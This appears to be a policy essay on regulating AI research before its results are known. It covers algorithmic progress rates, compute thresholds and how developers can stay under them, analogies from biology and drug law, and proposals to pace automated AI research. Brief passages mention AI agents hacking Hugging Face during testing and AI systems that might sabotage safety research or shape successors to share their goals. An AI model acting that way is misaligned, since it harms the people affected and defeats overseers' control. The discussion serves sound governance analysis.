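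*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) suggests how both sides could be right. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed several well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They also found that the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one.

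Extrapolating from these results, they attribute 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale. The extrapolation is long, covering about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out.

An idea that takes a lot of computing power to use fully may take little to discover. A team with eight chips invented the Transformer in 2017. No plausible cap would have stopped them, and no inspector would have noticed them. But anyone who later wanted the full benefit of the Transformer needed a large data center, which inspectors can find.

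The newest papers don't settle how much compute AI research needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) still lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) leaves that bottleneck out of its model and examines what happens as AI systems take over more of the research. In 49% of its simulations, AI progress then speeds itself up even with no additional chips or human researchers.

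Automated research would change what inspectors have to look for. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, which makes them easier to find than a person working on paper. But a company running a model to do research may look much like a company running it to answer customers. And a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, according to Barnett's 2026 paper.

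For now, much of the work happens in places governments can identify. Barnett argues that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. The companies also talk openly about what they want to build. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, has written that AI systems "can eventually help make even smarter AI systems". An official can ask such a company about its research plans without guessing what it will discover.

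The second obstacle therefore still applies to early ideas, which a small team almost anywhere might have. It is much weaker for testing those ideas later at full scale, at least while a few companies do most of that testing.

### How ideas spread

DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations that Barnett's 2025 study catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. It could read about the other twelve in published papers. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Even a secret method is easier to reproduce once a product shows that it works, because rivals then know it is worth looking for.

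As methods spread and improve, a fixed capability gets cheaper. Suppose that a model with that capability takes C operations to train today, and that the requirement halves every h months. After t months it is

C × 2^(−t/h)

If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every h months, a tenfold reduction takes about 3.32 × h months. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that h was about 8 months, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with other estimates. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require 10²⁵ in about 27 months.

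Most newer estimates show faster progress. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the most efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a yearly fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results. In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

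Some estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using models, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time | Time to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
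|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 59 months |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

Ho's best guess, that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, cuts the wait in the example from 27 months to 12. The difference matters for existing controls. Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese company can still rent about 333 B200s from one operator, which can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within that allowance in about 44 months at the 2024 rate, or about 20 months at Ho's.

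These calculations treat the rate as constant, which it may not be. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, costs will fall more slowly for anyone with a small cluster. The historical estimates are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which family of Llama models they used to measure the effect of extra compute.

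Much of the progress may also come from better data, including data generated by stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. If developers can't access the best models' outputs, the compute they need may therefore fall more slowly than these figures suggest. This is a reason to take distillation seriously even if nobody can keep methods secret.

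### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Supporters of compute controls reply that better methods help everybody. If two laboratories become ten times as efficient, the one with 16 times as much compute still has 16 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods). Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen this reply, because methods that work best at large scale are most helpful to the laboratory with more chips.

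But the same ratio can mean a shorter lead in time. Suppose a follower's training runs are 16 times smaller than the leader's, and both grow fourfold a year, roughly the pace that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for the largest runs over the past decade. If methods improve tenfold a year, the follower will match the leader's current model in about nine months. At the 2024 rate of improvement, it would take about 14 months.

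IFP estimates that Chinese models are 6.5 months behind, which is fairly close to the first figure. The comparison is rough, because IFP's 16-fold gap is between national totals and because distillation probably helps the followers too. But it does suggest that a country can have a large advantage in compute and only a short lead in time, which makes the results of the chip controls less puzzling.

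How much the lead matters depends on what a government is worried about. In a military or commercial race, a nine-month lead may matter a lot. A lead helps less against a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The leaders will reach that capability first, but the cost of reaching it will keep falling for everyone else. A government can use the time to prepare defenses, but it can't assume that the capability will stay with the companies it regulates.

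A government could also try to slow the improvement of AI directly. Barnett argues in a 2026 paper that any pause longer than a few months would probably need restrictions on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people train it across scattered computers. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett acknowledges that these measures would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or if governments refused to let inspectors into classified programs.

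The spread of ideas is the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome. Lawmakers can specify a dangerous capability without knowing how someone will achieve it, and inspectors can find most large experiments, but nobody can take back a method that thousands of engineers already know. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that had let companies tamper with chip monitoring could still fix the problem.

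Governments that regulate by compute therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller computers to control the same capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that even if training methods become only three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, or 90 days on about 14,300 B200s, will take the same time on about 143 B200s in two years, and those fit in two racks.

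## How other fields regulate research before its results are known

Officials who regulate other sciences also have to act without knowing what researchers will find. A biologist who alters a virus can't be sure how the new one will behave, and a company that gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer doesn't know whether it will do harm. In the United States, both still often need permission, though this depends on who pays for the work and what they want to do with the result.

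### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including dangerous ones.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon some worthwhile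 work.

The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the experiments and that a scientist who cheated could not publish the results. The moratorium was also narrow and brief. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

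The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned those precautions into guidelines in 1976. They required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and they prohibited a few experiments altogether. NIH relaxed many of the requirements over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

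The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules, an institution that accepts the money must have a biosafety committee and report serious accidents within 30 days. A company without NIH money could ignore the guidelines. This soon mattered, because one of the signatories, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, whether or not it received NIH money.

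The guidelines have lasted half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards but requires less paperwork for low-risk research. The new policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

### Permission to test a drug on people

Congress tightened American drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The company that wanted to sell it in the United States never got approval, but it had been able to give the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients without the government's permission.

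A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Legally, it is asking for an exemption from the rule against shipping a new drug before the agency approves it for sale. The company submits its animal results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the trial, and the agency has 30 days to object. Under the regulation quoted in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, no investigator may give the drug to anyone until the application takes effect.

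The agency can object by imposing a clinical hold, which delays a trial or stops one that has already begun. One ground for a hold is that the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The agency can therefore stop a trial because a drug's effects are uncertain, whereas in Collingridge's dilemma uncertainty makes it harder for the regulator to act.

Companies disliked this power. When the FDA was writing the rules, one commenter wanted it to delay most holds until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied that the procedure had to suit reviewers who had very little time to decide. Under the current rules, officials try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.

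These rules do not restrict the invention of drugs. A chemist can design a molecule, make it and test it on animals without applying to start a human trial. The agency inspects trial records. Companies also have a strong incentive to comply, because they need the agency's approval to sell the drug and secret trials would not help them get it. The same incentive applies to privately funded and foreign companies that want American customers. A company can still run its first trial abroad, and the agency may accept the results if the trial met its standards and inspectors can check the data.

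The 30-day wait is a small part of the delay. Preparing an application can take years of laboratory and animal work, and the later trials take longer still. If the drug turns out to work, much of the harm from the delay falls on patients who could have used it earlier.

### The pause on pathogen experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Virologists do it partly to learn which changes might let an animal virus spread among people. In 2012 two teams published papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air, and critics worried about accidents and terrorism.

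On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 18 projects that might be affected. Work under federal contracts had to stop, but the government only asked researchers who already had grants, and laboratories with other funding, to pause.

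Officials expected to agree on a new policy within a year, but it took 38 months, until NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Two bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 did not get money for the paused experiments until 2019, according to *Research Reviews* by ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. In the meantime, the researchers could spend their grants on other work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team had written one of the 2012 papers, told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team had studied mutations without using live virus and would now propose testing them in it.

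The pause's definition also had a serious gap. NIH kept funding experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology (Reason, 2025). Emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know show that an NIH committee had decided the work did not meet the definition. Some of the hybrid viruses from the experiments later made mice with certain human genes sicker. Critics and officials still dispute whether the committee was right. Either way, it had to predict how viruses would behave before anyone had made them, and it belonged to the agency funding the work.

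From 2017 a separate panel in the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals. A project had to meet eight criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that researchers could always satisfy this by choosing a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. The panel reviewed only four projects before the framework ended. It accepted two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. *Reason* fairly complained that the panel saw very few experiments, but its complaint that the panel allowed almost all of them is hard to reconcile with the two partial rejections.

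In 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, and the new policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. An independent body reviews less certain cases. An outcome counts only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research, the scientists must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

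Researchers have to declare in writing whether their work might be covered by the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those who say it isn't. If researchers violate the policy, they or their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which a colleague who exposes a fraud can receive part of what the government recovers.

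Critics have already called the policy too broad. Lipsitch, who favors stricter controls, thinks officials could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable (Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026)).

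The policy's largest gap is private research. According to a footnote in the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop such work at every American organization. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded experiments of this kind, but institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Private funding has already supported risky work. By 2017, a Canadian team funded by an American drug company had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA.

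The Federal Select Agent Program does cover private laboratories. It requires anyone in the United States who possesses certain listed pathogens, including the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, to register. But officials have to list a pathogen before the program covers it, so the program is less useful for pathogens that nobody has made yet.

The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research, including AI models that design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Officials plan to monitor this work for now, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

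### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register (2025)). While the order lasts, the office does not publish the application or grant the patent. An order can cover an invention that the government did not pay for and does not own. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

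The latest count, from the video *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543 patent secrecy orders in force. That fits the trend in the patent office's own totals, obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, which rose from 5,241 in fiscal 2011 to 5,784 in fiscal 2017. An order lasts a year, but agencies renew most of them. In fiscal 2017 the office imposed 132 new orders and lifted 28.

Few private inventors receive a secrecy order. In fiscal 2017, the patent office imposed 39 on inventions in which the government had no property interest, and according to the video, it imposed 18 in fiscal 2025. An order can seriously harm inventors, who may be unable to sell or even discuss their work, although the law lets them claim compensation. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the orders are justified, since the government has not published its current criteria. Officials have sometimes backed down, as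 in 1978, after two groups of inventors publicly protested orders on encryption devices.

Secrecy orders restrict disclosure after an invention has been made, so they don't stop the research itself. They also depend on inventors applying for patents. The government may never learn of a method that an inventor keeps as a trade secret, and an inventor who publishes before applying has already disclosed the work. A foreign laboratory that makes the same discovery independently can still publish it.

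### What AI developers need from the government

These controls work best when researchers need something that the government can withhold. Frontier AI developers need some of these things much less than biologists or drug companies do.

| Control | What the researcher needs | Who can avoid it | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines and pathogen funding rules | Federal research money | Privately funded and foreign laboratories | Government contracts, but most development money is private |
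| Pathogen registration | A listed pathogen | Laboratories working on unlisted ones | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| Drug trial permission | Permission to test, then approval to sell | Companies that neither test nor sell in the United States | Required approval before a large training run or a release |
| Secrecy orders | A patent | Inventors who never apply | Very little, since developers can publish methods or keep them secret |

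Funding conditions would probably be the least effective way to regulate AI research. A frontier developer that lost its federal grants and contracts could continue with investors' money, as Genentech could have without NIH funding. Chips are a better point of control, because a developer needs them before anybody knows what a training run will produce. But unlike a dangerous virus, a chip has thousands of harmless uses, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

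Biologists expected to publish their experiments, so their colleagues would have noticed a breach of the 1974 moratorium. A similar pause in AI might be easier to arrange because only a few companies can train frontier models, but those companies keep many of their methods secret and compete for customers. Each would need some way to check that the others had stopped, and we can learn little from 1974 about how to provide it.

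Drug regulation is the most useful example because it binds private companies and doesn't require officials to predict the result. But it fits AI imperfectly, since a stored drug can't hurt a patient, while an AI agent may cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. A company can also use an unreleased model to do more AI research. Government checks only before release would miss both risks, so a company might need the equivalent of permission for a human trial before it trains a model or first uses it internally.

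Governments therefore do regulate research with an uncertain outcome. Regulators rarely ban an unknown discovery, but they often set conditions on the experiments that might lead to it. Even the 2026 pathogen policy, the strictest of these rules on research, bans funding only for outcomes that officials could describe in advance.

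## Rules that reach AI development before a model is released

A drug company needs permission before it first tests a new compound on people, but no government requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model or starts using one internally. Laws in the European Union and California already put some duties on developers before release, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed going much further.

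### Compute thresholds in force

Most laws on frontier models use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, gives three reasons: engineers have established methods for measuring training compute, whoever runs the data center may be able to check the figure, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

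The experts still advised against using compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for a model's risk" and recommends using it as an initial filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a training run will cross it. The developer may argue that the model is safe despite its size. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

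These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The delays to the Act that it proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses such as hiring and did not change these dates.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This duty reaches furthest into development, because it covers models the company may never release. If a summary describes such a risk, state officials can't order the company to stop.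 The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so officials don't depend entirely on what management tells them.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and replace much of the bill with text close to California's.

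| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| In force | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
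| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials order a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's fine for a single violation.

### What the European exemptions leave out

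Article 2 of the EU AI Act distinguishes innovation from distribution in much the same way as people who want to regulate only use. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

A company that plans to sell its model in Europe may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, and must evaluate the model before releasing it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer can't safely leave the work on risk until just before launch.

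The Act does much less to regulate a model that never reaches a customer. Suppose a company trains a model in California and uses it only to help design the next one. The company hasn't supplied the first model to the European market, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. European officials could argue that the model was essential to its successor, because the Act's preamble exempts purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. But this argument would stretch the text.

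This gap was fairly small when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. It matters more now that companies use unreleased models for much of their own research, which is the activity that most worries supporters of pacing.

### Staying under the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 was too small for any of these laws. Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb, which is six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text:

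6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American ones. The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as posing a systemic risk, but only after someone has identified the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways a developer could get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a model heavily after its main training, enlarge an existing model instead of starting again, or train a new model with help from an old one, as in distillation. They estimate that reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the compute. The fourth way is to let the finished model work longer on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on answers can make up for roughly a hundredfold cut in training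 compute.

Lawmakers have dealt with some of this. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) in a model's compute total. The EU Act counts the compute used to generate training data. But a company that distills a competitor's model hasn't done the competitor's training. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

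A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Training runs keep growing, so it covers more models over time. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had crossed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2024, and no known model had crossed 10²⁶. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for any given capability, eventually to below the threshold. The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but legislators have to pass them.

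### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies is partly a response to these problems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that "the model" is a poor unit for regulation. Lawmakers designed their thresholds before reasoning models existed, and the thresholds missed the first ones even though they were plainly at the frontier. If developers learn to make models that continually update their own weights, there may be no finished model to measure.

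A duty on the company avoids this problem. It can cover security, internal use and incident handling for any model, however the company made it. Auditors can also check a company's spending from its accounts, which is easier than working out how many computing operations went into a model derived from several earlier ones.

Choosing which companies the rules should cover is harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a test based on size may catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Such a test can also miss a small firm doing frontier research. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion with no product to sell, so a test based on revenue would not have covered it. Spending on AI research is a better measure than revenue because it rises before the company has anything to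 release.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use a compute threshold to identify frontier developers, then use revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has no equivalent law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Officials see only what a developer agrees to show them, and a company that declines can still release its model. When officials became worried about Fable 5 later that month, they used export law to restrict it.

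In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei called the order an incremental step and asked for much more. He wanted outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airliner.

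Amodei had not asked for this earlier. He says the Collingridge dilemma was a good reason to avoid detailed rules in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, including SB 53 and RAISE, to collect evidence for stricter rules later. This was a reasonable way to regulate under uncertainty, and close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. It depends on lawmakers acting once they have the evidence.

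### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Testing before release does not address models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei followed with an essay in September. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that such a plan needs an agreed standard for the pace, a way to check that companies keep to it, and a government willing to allow it. They note that the science of checking is young and that Trump had shown no interest.

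Amodei proposes checking laboratories through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with about the same access as an employee. They could read logs and internal messages, examine unreleased models and investigate incidents. Anthropic has begun working with some. A White House accord with the industry recommended similar steps, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who keep examiners on site.

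METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. That is sensible, and withholding them might even help pace AI development, but it leaves readers unable to check the conclusions.

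Bank examiners report everything to a regulator that keeps it confidential. AI evaluators would need the same arrangement, because a regulator that received only the public version of a METR report couldn't enforce much with it. Regulators also have to act on what they learn. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

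Evaluators also need to know what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a company's research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Each of the pacing proposals below depends on at least one of these measurements.

### Making a new model wait

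The November essay proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to Parekh, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

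The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, had proposed a longer wait in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also delay when an AI system could sabotage safety research or shape its successor to share its goals.

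The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finishes a better model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest model about an eighth of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so three quarters of the time. With a nine-month wait, they would always be using a model two or three generations old.

To enforce a wait, officials would need to know when training ended and which model did each piece of internal work. A company's logs should contain this information, but the company could still evade the rule by describing a big improvement as a minor update, or capability research as security work. Amodei's version would also require someone to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. A rule that applies to every new frontier model avoids that judgment.

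SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would write a waiting period into state law from April 2027 and limit the share of compute that large developers may use for frontier research. It leaves the length of the wait and the size of the limit blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but list several ways around it. For example, a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research as an ordinary customer, and the results might reach the developer.

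They worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. They think methods are probably improving so fast that a new model just under this limit could beat the older, larger models that the wait would allow. Epoch AI's best guess, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, doesn't quite support this. At that rate, they improve by a factor of 5.6 in nine months, so the new small model would match a nine-month-old model trained with 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. By most estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 were already bigger than that. But progress may be faster than the best guess, and a small model can gain a lot from distilling a large one. The exemption also becomes more useful to developers every year, so removing it would be safer.

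The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies should have to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. Outsiders could then see what the most capable research model can do, without inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. One danger is that a company eager to use a model internally would rush to release it.

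### Dividing up the chips

A government could instead limit the compute used for research. The simplest of the AI Futures Project's four options is a temporary pause, which officials could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.

Their more lasting version would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including the research and training that make models more capable.

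If those were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 5,000 of them could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. That many chips would also be plenty for small experiments, since the researchers who invented the Transformer used eight. The rule would mainly restrict large training runs and the testing of ideas at full scale.

The rule would still slow a company down considerably. If the company had previously used half its chips for capability research, a 5% limit would cut that by nine tenths. At Epoch AI's rate, better methods would make up for a tenfold cut in about a year, although they would probably improve more slowly while every company had fewer chips for research. The company could also increase its research compute by buying more chips, since the limit is a percentage of its total. Lifland and colleagues therefore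 propose that the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the percentages.

Auditors would need to see what every large group of chips was doing and agree on how to measure computing power. If they counted chips, a company could use B200s for research and older H100s for customers. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so if 5% of the company's chips were B200s, they would supply about 11% of its computing power. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to exploit that too.

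It is even harder to tell safety research from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began largely as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. An auditor reviewing that work in 2020 could have made a good case for either label.

Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of the work they count as safety, with limited exceptions, so that an auditor doesn't have to judge whether it qualifies. A company has little reason to use a quarter of its chips on improvements that it must give to its competitors. But the rule would also discourage safety research that depends on commercial secrets, and some results, such as new ways to make a model help with a weapon, are too dangerous to publish. The more exceptions there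 are for such work, the more often an auditor has to judge it after all.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work directly. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to get around it. They exempt some activities because counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both conditions but leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They count doubtful cases as capability work, since they think wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. They also exempt work that uses very little compute, which makes the rule easier to enforce but leaves out small experiments, some of which have produced important ideas.

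### Measuring capability by prediction

In his September essay, Amodei considered limiting the compute used for capability research, but according to Parekh he now prefers limits on capability itself. A company could exceed a limit only if its safety and security had improved to match. This would reward companies for making models safer, whereas a limit on compute would hold back safe and dangerous designs equally.

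Somebody then has to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity in November 2026. Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. For a test text of N tokens, its average error, called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

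Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

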